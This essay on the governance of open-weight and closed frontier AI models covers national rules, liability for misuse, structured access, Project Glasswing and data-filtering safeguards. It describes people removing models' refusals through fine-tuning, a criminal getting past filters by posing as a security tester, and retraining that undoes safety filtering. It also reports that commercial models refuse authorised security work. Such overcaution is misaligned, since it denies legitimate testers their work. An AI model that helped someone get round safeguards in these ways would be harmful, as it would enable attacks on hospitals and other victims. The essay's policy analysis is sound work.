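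Some evidence suggests that such countries want openness. Özcan and colleagues report that 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public in a declaration at the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The declaration did not distinguish advanced models from ordinary ones, so a government can support it without accepting the risks of a model like GLM-5.3.

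People within a country can also have no say in a release. Those who appear in fake sexual images made with downloadable image generators usually had no influence over whether the generators were released, and many had no use for them. Their complaint is that the developer made them bear the harm so that others could benefit, and that complaint remains even if openness benefits the public on average.

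Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem without solving it. If two of three agents want to go ahead but almost all of the millions of people affected object, a vote among the three seems wrong. A vote limited to those capable of acting may also be biased, because it leaves out people who could have developed the capability but thought it was a bad idea. For example, a country that had decided against building dangerous models would have no vote on whether others should publish them.

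An authority deciding on a release should hear from the people most exposed to harm, publish its answer to their objections, and let them challenge decisions that ignored those objections. This is a more realistic demand than a worldwide referendum on each model, which nobody can hold. It would give these people much less power than a veto, which would let any one country stop a release that most others wanted. It also differs from compensating people after a release harms them, which gives them no say beforehand.

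### The American voluntary framework

The executive order of June 2026 required officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful AI models before release. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

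Officials finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at officials' request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". The public launch had to wait until officials agreed in July. Conner argues that a company that has just seen what happened to a competitor can't treat such a request as optional.

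The main reply to this charge is that a request isn't legally binding. An analysis in Just Security argued in June that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme with no basis in statute. But a company that refused the request might not win its case until months later, after it had missed its planned launch. The charge is therefore persuasive as a description of the pressure on companies, whatever the request's legal status.

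A formal licence would be better in some ways, because it would normally come with published criteria and a right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the arrangement the worst version of licensing, because the government had acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly. He wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He warns that an administration could otherwise secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and refuse the other. This example is hypothetical, but nobody outside the government could currently rule it out. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that by October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access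 to its text, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

The Trump administration's AI framework has little effect on open models. Companies can submit closed models for review, but the administration left open models out, and the framework explicitly places no restrictions on them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The United States therefore puts more pressure on closed models, which their developers can still withdraw, than on open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

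Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights. It isn't settled whether the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects publishing weights as speech. Vagle (2026) recommends in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections without waiting for an answer. A developer could then at least demand reasons and a hearing before an official stopped a release.

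### The European rules

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content. Developers that use a free and open-source licence may be exempt from some of the documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that come with the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of such models, including open ones, must notify the Commission while developing them and take steps to make them safe and secure.

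The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, adds that the EU's AI Office can demand a model's removal and that any person or company may file a complaint. The American framework doesn't offer people outside the industry a formal way to complain.

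A regulator can have formal powers over a model without being able to control it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. An order to remove an open-weight model would also not affect copies that people had already downloaded. For open models, the requirement to notify the Commission during development is therefore more useful than the power to remove them, if 36 people can act on the notifications in time.

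### China's two aims

In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, said that countries should "encourage open source and openness", but his next point was the need for security and "controllability". China's 2023 rules on generative AI give equal emphasis to development and security. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading Xi's remark as unconditional support for openness, and thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance development and security.

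The Chinese government could stop a company from publishing weights. Webster infers that officials did not consider the risk from DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. Open releases bring China goodwill, foreign users and a way to undercut expensive American models. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change this policy, because the state already monitors the platforms they would need to reach people. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests would be more likely to change it.

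If he is right, other countries' access to the best open models depends on whether Chinese officials think releasing them serves China's interests. Foreign users can keep the weights they already have, but they have no more influence over that decision than over a US government order.

### Are safety rules a cover for protecting incumbents?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its interests, often by keeping out competitors. David Sacks and other critics accuse closed developers that warn about open weights of regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

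AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) explains how a rule could favour closed developers without mentioning them. Closed developers keep control of their models, so they can more easily comply with licences and export controls. An open developer can't promise to monitor users or withdraw a released model. A law that required either would ban every open model it covered, however harmless. The article predicts a "digital feudalism" in which businesses have to rent essential tools from a few companies.

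Defenders of such rules reply that open developers are at a disadvantage because open release really is riskier. This is true of some rules. If a model could help a novice start a pandemic, the fact that its developer can't withdraw it is a good reason to treat it differently. But regulators can base a rule on what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards, and leave harmless open models alone.

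Closed developers can also point out that they have supported rules that would bind them. Anthropic supported a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and civil penalties. OpenAI backed a weaker version without them. Anthropic would have had to pay for its own tests, which counts against the simplest version of the charge but does not refute it, because a large company can bear a fixed cost more easily. Tests that cost $2 million a year would be a minor expense for Anthropic, but a university might not be able to afford them.

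Industry can also influence a decision to leave open models unregulated, since chipmakers and hosting companies have their own reasons to lobby against restrictions. Legislators can reduce industry influence on both sides by applying the same capability tests to open and closed models, exempting weak models whoever makes them, paying for small developers' tests, and letting people without a financial interest set the thresholds. AI Frontiers opposes most restrictions but would accept outside evaluation before release and a written account of the decision. It also argued in August 2025 that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. GLM-5.3's results have since weakened that argument for hacking, but they don't show that the companies calling for restrictions should write them.

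## Who answers for the harm when a released model is misused?

Suppose a gang uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network and lock its records, and a patient dies because surgeons have to postpone her operation. The gang is to blame, but the police may never find it. Her family may therefore ask whether the people who supplied the model should also answer for her death, by explaining their decisions, paying compensation or facing punishment.

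When a gang uses a model in an attack, open release makes it easier for a victim's family to hold the developer to account but harder to hold the gang to account. If the developer published the weights, the family's expert can download the same model and test how easily its refusals can be removed, but nobody may have a record of what the gang asked it to do. If the model is closed, the developer probably has that record, but the expert needs the developer's cooperation or a court order to test the model properly, and the developer may have changed it since the attack.

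### One attack through two chains

In the open case, a developer publishes a model's weights. A programmer removes the model's refusals and posts the altered copy on a model-sharing site. A small company downloads the copy and rents it out by the hour without keeping logs. A gang member pays to use it against the hospital.

Each of them could have prevented the attack. Before publishing the model, the developer could have tested what it would do without its refusals. The programmer could have kept the altered copy to himself, and the rental company could have checked its customers. The site could have taken the copy down if it had noticed, but Casper and colleagues point out that such sites struggle to find models that break their rules. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards.

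The police have to work backwards from the attack. The hospital's logs show the intruder's commands but may not show which model wrote them. If the police seize a computer with the weights on it, they may be able to trace where the weights came from. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks that developers can build into weights, and methods that determine from the weights alone which models a model was derived from. These methods don't identify the person who used the model. If the gang had run the model on its own hardware, the police would also have no rental company to question.

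In the closed case, the gang member opens an account under a false name and gets past the filters by posing as a security tester. One company now does the work of the developer, the site and the rental company. It could have spotted the attack and closed the account, and it can give the police the conversations and payment details. But it has a reason to play down its mistakes, and it holds most of the evidence about them.

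### Does the criminal's choice excuse the supplier?

The developer can't escape responsibility for the death just by saying that the gang chose freely to attack the hospital, because blame is not a fixed amount that one person can pass to another. If a man says he will kill his neighbour and a shopkeeper then sells him the knife he uses, the man is a murderer, but the shopkeeper has also done something seriously wrong.

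Supplying something that a criminal later uses is not enough to make the supplier responsible. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks it implausible that the developer should have to pay for the theft. American courts have similarly ruled that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. But Ramakrishnan also calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse.

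One difference between the programming tutor and the hospital case is how much the developer could foresee. Every developer knows that somebody will misuse a general-purpose model somehow, just as every knife-maker knows it about knives. The developer in the hospital case could also foresee that someone would almost certainly remove the refusals, and could have tested before release whether the altered model was able to break into a weakly defended network.

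Responsibility also depends on what preventing the harm would require. Withholding a model to stop one thief would deprive millions of people of a good programming tutor, whereas testing an altered copy costs little compared with training the model. A closed provider that hears about a suspicious account and leaves it open for another month has even less of an excuse, since closing it would mean losing one customer.

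### "Someone else would have released it"

The developer may also argue that the gang would have used another model. This is a good argument if an equivalent model was already available on the day of release, because the release then added little danger. The argument is much weaker if it relies on a prediction that a rival will soon publish an equivalent. The prediction may be wrong, and even if it is right, the hospital might have used the months in between to repair its network.

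The excuse also fails when everyone uses it. Suppose two companies publish equally dangerous models on the same day, each knowing about the other's plans. Each can truthfully say that holding back its own model would have changed nothing. If that excused them both, only the gang would answer for a death that the two companies could have prevented together. Similarly, two people who separately put a lethal dose of poison in the same drink are both to blame, even though either dose alone would have killed the victim.

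The availability of substitutes still affects what a developer ought to do. If withholding a model would protect nobody and publishing it would help many hospitals, publication may be the better choice. The justification is the benefit to the hospitals, so it doesn't apply to a developer that expects only to win customers from its rival. A rival's carelessness also doesn't excuse a developer from testing its own model.

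### When withholding does the harm

Now suppose that the developer keeps its model private, and that the hospital's technicians could have used it to find the flaw that let the gang in. Most people would judge this developer less harshly, because it did not give the gang a tool for the attack and nobody has to give strangers everything that might help them. That is reasonable as a general rule, but it is less convincing if the developer knew about the particular danger and could easily have helped. If its own tests had found that flaw, it could have told the software's maker without releasing the model, and its silence would be hard to defend.

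Refusing to help is also harder to justify when the provider knows who is asking. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that commercial models regularly refuse authorised security work, even when testers have a contract and written permission, and gives the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. Refusing an anonymous request may stop a criminal, but that reason mostly no longer applies once the provider has checked that the request comes from a hospital.

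A developer that worries only about being sued will withhold too much, because the family of a patient who dies in an attack that used a released model can sue, but nobody can name the patients whom a withheld model would have saved. Ramakrishnan makes a related objection to strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. He argues that it makes developers bear all the costs of a useful activity when they receive only some of the benefits. This objection is especially strong for a developer that gives its weights away.

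### Does responsibility follow control?

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) proposes holding each party responsible for the decisions it controlled. Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source program for building websites, and supports open weights. Under his proposal, developers would answer for testing and release, and hosting sites for recording where a file came from and whether it is intact. Companies that build products would answer for what their systems can reach and do without a person's approval, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with road safety, where carmakers certify that their cars meet government standards, drivers need licences, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

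These layered duties suit the hospital case because several people could have prevented the attack at different points. They also avoid putting the whole burden on the developer just because it is easiest to find and has the most money.

Taken literally, though, the principle rewards a developer for giving up control. A closed provider would have to answer for failing to notice the gang. A developer that published the same model would answer for less because it couldn't monitor users or close their accounts, even though publishing the model had made the gang harder to stop. Just as a bar owner would still have duties if he left the bottles on the pavement and went home, a developer should still have duties after it gives up control.

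A developer chooses whether to publish a model's weights and can't reverse that choice, so it should answer for the consequences it could foresee at the time. Buytaert accepts something like this for the worst dangers. If a model made catastrophic harm much easier, he writes, its release "could be the last moment anyone had meaningful control". He would let a government block a release if there was clear evidence that the model would make mass casualties or comparable harm much easier, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous.

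Buytaert does not count fraud or ordinary abuse as catastrophic. Such harm may well be too small to justify blocking a release, but a developer that could have foreseen it may still owe compensation.

Judging the developer by what it could foresee on the day of release also limits its responsibility. It could hardly have planned for a criminal retraining the model two years later with new methods and giving it tools that did not exist at release. A closed provider has no such cut-off, because it can still respond when it learns of new attacks.

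### What courts and legislators have decided

The ordinary legal claim would be negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Mishcon de Reya wrote in July that there was no precedent on whether a company is negligent if it releases an open-weight model that later enables a large attack. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that giving a model away should not excuse a company from taking reasonable care, even if the release benefits the public. He traces the opposite view to a discredited legal theory that charities could not be sued for the harm they did.

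The Trump administration wants to limit such claims. In March 2026 it recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", according to *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* (Kraus, 2026). Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares this to the statutory defences that protect American gun manufacturers. The law firm Proskauer notes that the proposal falls short of full immunity because states could still enforce their general laws. Under such a law, the family's case would probably fail if their lawyers argued that the developer should pay for the gang's crime, but it might survive if they argued that the developer designed the model carelessly.

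The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, has drafted two bills for American legislators that would do the opposite. Under the institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a developer could escape liability by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. This defence would fail if the developer should have known that the release would make the alteration possible, so it would not cover the removal of refusals. The hosting site and the rental company could also be liable if they helped cause the harm. The family would still have to show that the model was defective. A court deciding this would consider whether the developer monitored use and could withdraw the model, which puts any open-weight developer at a disadvantage.

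The second bill, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), covers only catastrophes, which include 100 deaths, $1 billion in property damage or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. For five years after release, a developer that published weights would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes involving any altered copy. Hosting sites, deployers and users would be exempt, though other laws would still apply to them. A single patient's death would not qualify unless the attack also seriously disrupted infrastructure.

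Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability can be limited to models with abnormally dangerous abilities. A model that can attack a power grid by itself might qualify, but it is unclear whether one that finds flaws in complicated code, or even simple code, should. The second bill partly avoids this problem by basing its threshold on the harm done. He also warns that any liability, including for negligence, discourages developers from investigating risks, because their findings could be used against them in court. The first bill tries to counter this by requiring developers to keep their test results for six years and letting courts draw conclusions against those that can't produce them. Ramakrishnan thinks lawsuits are not enough, and that independent experts or officials need the power to check models in advance.

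### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Victims must prove that a product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, that was within its control.

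Control in this sense includes the ability to supply updates. The provider of a hosted model clearly has that ability, but the developer of an open-weight model can only offer a corrected version. Courts will have to decide whether that counts as control.

The patient's family might still lose. The European Union's directive requires courts to consider foreseeable misuse, but the examples in its preamble are inattentive machine operators and children, not extortionists. If a court did find the model defective, the gang's part in the death would not reduce what the developer owed the family. The hospital could not claim for its own losses, because the directive compensates only individuals.

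The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts weights as a hobby would probably be exempt, and a company that built a product on those weights would be liable for defects in them. Releasing software for free is not enough to qualify, since businesses often give products away for commercial reasons. Moonshot, which publishes weights and sells access to the same models, would struggle to argue that its releases are non-commercial.

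Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes liable as its manufacturer. The programmer who posted the altered copy for free might therefore escape liability. The EU's separate AI Act also leaves a gap. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the official guidelines do not specify who must ensure compliance when someone changes a model too little to create a new one, even though small changes can introduce new risks. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* considers imposing duties directly on people who modify models, but warns that there are too many of them to regulate easily. It also considers requiring the original developer to restrict modifications, which an open-weight developer can't do once the weights are public.

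### Tracing one user means watching all of them

A closed provider can trace the gang member only if it keeps records on all its users, because it does not know in advance who will commit a crime. Those records may include a doctor's notes or a journalist's conversations about a source. In 2024 the US government agency NTIA listed confidentiality among the benefits of open weights. The law firm Mishcon de Reya uses open-weight models for work in which the data cannot leave the firm's systems.

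Even accurate monitoring affects many innocent people. Suppose ten million people use a service and 100 of them are planning attacks. Software that flags 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users would flag 99 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers. The provider would have to read those customers' conversations or close their accounts without reading them. A careful attacker with a stolen identity might still be impossible to trace.

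Keeping records longer makes them more useful to investigators, but it also increases the damage they can do if someone steals them or a government demands them to find its critics. The 30 days of records that Anthropic kept for Fable 5 would not help a hospital that discovered a break-in two months later. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would require developers to keep logs of their models' behaviour for at least six years, and those logs could well include what customers wrote.

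## Which arrangements lie between open and closed, and what do they cost?

A provider has to watch all its users partly because it knows little about them. If it first checked who they were, it could let a hospital's security staff do things it doesn't allow strangers to do. It could also let an auditor examine a model's internals without giving her a copy of the model.

Whether an auditor can inspect a model without being able to misuse it depends on what she wants to know. She usually wants information about the model, not the work an attacker would have it do. If she is testing whether it marks down job applications from women, the developer can run her test on its own servers and send back the scores, which would be useless to an attacker. Inspection is harder to separate from misuse when she is testing for dangerous abilities. To find out whether a model can write a working attack on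 a hospital's network, she has to have it try, and if it succeeds, she has an attack she could use.

| Arrangement | What chosen people can inspect | What they could misuse | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface to a hosted model | Outputs and some internal measurements | Little, if the developer checks requests | Yes |
| Secure facility for auditors | Everything, including the weights | Whatever they manage to take out | Yes, but they keep what they learned |
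| Gated download | Everything in the file | The whole model, unmonitored | No |
| Hosted access for vetted professionals | Outputs, with fewer refusals | The model's strongest abilities, monitored | Yes |
| Staged release | More at each stage | More at each stage | Only until the weights come out |

### How the arrangements work and fail

Toby Shevlane (2022) used the term "structured access" for arrangements in which a developer controls how people use a model without giving them full access to it. An ordinary API is the simplest example. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that structured access designed for researchers and auditors could provide some of the benefits of open weights with less risk, though it has its own shortcomings.

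In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager studied what access outside researchers need beyond an ordinary API, to help design special interfaces for research. A researcher might send the developer a program that records the model's activations while it reads 10,000 job applications. The developer would run the program on its own computers and return the measurements without releasing the weights. But the developer could see what she was looking for, refuse her request, or connect her to a different version from the one it sells. To guard against such a switch, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights in advance, and an independent engineer could check that the test ran on those weights. Anthropic used such fingerprints in April 2026 to commit itself to descriptions of software flaws that it could not yet safely publish.

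A secure facility allows deeper inspection. The auditor works with the weights in a guarded room, on a computer with no outside connection, and someone checks her notes for secrets before she leaves. Whoever removes secrets from her notes can also remove embarrassing findings. METR's six days at OpenAI's offices raised this problem, although METR was studying records of what the models had done, not their weights. A neutral host could run the room, with a written list of what counts as a secret and an outsider to settle disputes. Even then, a small university might not be able to send anyone for long enough to do useful work.

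With a gated download, the developer approves people and then sends them the file. If each of 200 recipients had a 1% chance of leaking the file or having it stolen, the chance of at least one leak or theft would be about 87%. A gated download may be acceptable for a model that would do little harm if it became public, but it is a poor way to share a dangerous one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, suggest that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes, though they say this would take careful new design. Researchers are working on encrypted weights that run only with authorisation, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that nobody has yet demonstrated the method on a frontier model.

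A developer can also let vetted professionals, such as security testers, use a hosted model that refuses fewer requests. A tester can use it to attack systems with their owners' permission, but she learns hardly anything about how the developer trained it. The developer has to trust her not to misuse the model. An impostor or a dishonest employee could misuse it, though the developer can watch for this and close the account.

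### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that the company did not plan to release it to the public. Anthropic instead offered the model to eleven named partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company set aside up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations.

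Anthropic chose partners mainly by how many other people depended on their software. This rule is sensible because a fix to a widely used operating system protects millions of people who will never use the model. But it favoured large American companies, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Anthropic may well have had good reasons to choose all three anyway, but outsiders had to rely on its own account of them.

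In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations based in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that a successful attack on these organisations' code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The programme had reached about 200 organisations, but Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools this strong.

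European banks and governments were among those waiting for access. In late April, JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic had publicly named as testing the model, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026), although Bank of America was testing it too. When euro-area finance ministers met that spring to discuss Mythos, The Next Web reported that no European government had access, though Britain's AI Security Institute got to test it. The White House had spent several weeks blocking a proposal to give access to about 70 more organisations.

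In July, Harriet Rees, a bank executive who advises the British government, said very few banks in Britain had access to Anthropic's Mythos, most of them the British arms of American lenders. Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, adds that big British banks still had no date for getting it. Some outsiders accepted the restriction. Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said everyone was trying to get access but it was right to limit it for now, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

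The partners benefited quickly. Anthropic reported that by late May they had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. A partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

Open-source software improved more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and reported flaws to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The table combines May figures recorded by the security project Openwall (2026) with November figures from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard.

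| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Flaws reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled, but the number still unfixed tripled. These counts leave out some unannounced fixes, as well as flaws that Anthropic had found but not yet reported, which were over 90% of the total when VulnCheck checked. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to write fixes.

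More staff might have helped these projects more than a better model. In three weeks, companies used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws, and Anthropic attributes their speed largely to their working on their own code. But most of Anthropic's support for defenders came as credits for using its models. In August it added a further $35 million in credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits can help volunteers write fixes, but they don't pay for the time volunteers spend checking them.

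Nearly all the evidence for the programme's success comes from Anthropic. After the May report, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was refusing to release details and simply saying "trust us". He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic does publish details of a flaw once its confidentiality period ends, so outsiders can check some of the results. VulnCheck found 18 flaws in these records that had been fixed before Anthropic reported them.

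### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which it had trained partly to find such flaws. Z.ai had announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested it in controlled settings. It also published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan other projects if their maintainers asked. The research firm SemiAnalysis says Z.ai had worked with security teams in China, and describes 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high in severity. Axios reported that more than 1,000 were high or critical.

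Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, said that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights before (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Concordia later wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Z.ai, so it is not a neutral judge of the company.

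The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of good staged release, in which Z.ai gave access first to vetted partners, then to more users through the API, and published the weights once the safety tests were complete. The stages seem to have overlapped more than this suggests. While the weights were still private, anyone could use the hosted model with a subscription starting at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, before the two weeks ended.

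A short delay can still be useful. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing in stages because a developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still controls the model. During two weeks of hosted use, Z.ai could have seen what people were trying to do with the model, and its partners might have found a fault serious enough to stop publication. But Z.ai had said at the launch that the weights would follow in two weeks, and a delay that ends on a preset date is a weaker check than one that ends only when the model passes a stated test.

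Two weeks was also too short for most defenders. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, and users then had to install the patches. Researchers conventionally wait about 45 days after a patch appears before publishing the details of a flaw. A flaw reported on the day of Z.ai's announcement and patched in the average time would therefore have stayed confidential until mid-October, six weeks after the weights came out. On Commey's baseline figures, a defender-first window of two weeks succeeds about 9% of the time. The delay could have helped Z.ai's partners fix their most urgent problems, but it could do little for others, such as a hospital that didn't know about GLM-5.3.

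Under the framework, a developer may publish a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. Its threshold for danger is lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer can't supervise how an open-weight model is used. These are good principles, but the framework leaves the borders between zones to a "holistic judgment". A developer that wants to publish can therefore put its own model in the yellow zone, and outsiders would find it hard to prove that the model was red.

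Z.ai kept one restriction after publishing its model. Blanco reports that the licence requires a company with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a Z.ai security review before it hosts the model for others. The requirement affects the largest cloud companies, but a criminal gang will ignore it.

### Can a developer make published weights safer?

Once a model is published, the only safeguards left are those within the model itself. The most promising of these is to leave hazardous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents about dangerous biology. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and for some of the data a small model then selected which of these to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing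 power needed for training.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects and much worse on exam questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They also withstood over ten times as much hostile retraining as models whose safeguards were added after training. But they could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

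Filtering can have a smaller effect. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, it reduced a model's score on questions about harmful subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin above chance fell by a third. Scores on standard tests did not fall significantly.

Later work has raised doubts about how long the protection lasts. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The filtering was selective and mattered more in larger models. As the models grew, the filtered ones gained only about 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. But further training restored the lost ability at a cost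 that a private individual could afford. Maiwald and colleagues think the same is true of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, if an attacker has suitable data and the skill to use it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) goes further and argues that filtering may have added little or no tamper resistance to those models.

These results are compatible with the original finding, because making a very cheap attack ten times as expensive achieves little.

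Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science and badly for general attitudes, such as willingness to refuse. They leave open whether it can limit hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score fell only slightly after Moonshot's cuts, which suggests that this will be difficult. Other researchers have tried to remove knowledge from trained models, or to make refusals survive later fine-tuning. According to Z.ai and Concordia's framework, these safeguards typically fail against the full range of changes that someone with the weights can make.

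Researchers at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, have tested a way to get the effect of filtering without losing the knowledge altogether. They add a module, a separate group of artificial neurons, for each hazardous subject. Training on text about viruses changes only the virology module, which the developer can later delete, and leaves the rest of the model fixed. With four modules, each kept or deleted, a single training run produces 16 versions of the model.

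Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training the model on that module's subject, and the gap between versions with and without the module widened as the models grew. The paper stresses that the results are preliminary and that no Claude model uses the method. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they could do dangerous work. Some hazardous knowledge may also be too mixed up with general knowledge for any method to separate.

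If the method worked at full scale, a developer could publish the version without the virology module and let approved laboratories use the complete one on the developer's servers. Most people would then get most of the benefits of open weights. But deleting a module resisted retraining only about as well as filtering did, so a determined attacker might still recover the ability. Outside researchers also couldn't inspect the withheld module, which they would most want to check.

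### Who gets in, and who decides?

Vetting gives some applicants access to a model and denies it to others. A bank that can use the best model to search its software for security flaws is safer than a rival that can't, and it can advertise this to customers. The rival may accept being turned down if someone else's need was greater, but it is entitled to know how the developer decided whom to admit.

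Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has set published rules for security professionals who apply for access. Individuals and organisations can apply for Defense Access, for work such as investigating a break-in, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that test security by attacking systems with permission, and Anthropic aims to answer within two weeks. Specialized Access, the highest tier, covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and has no target response time. Anthropic moved the members of Project Glasswing into this tier.

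OpenAI has a similar programme, and vetting can be quick. A security researcher wrote in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) that Claude blocked his work one morning and Anthropic approved him that afternoon. Still, because two days is a long time during a break-in, defenders should apply before they need access.

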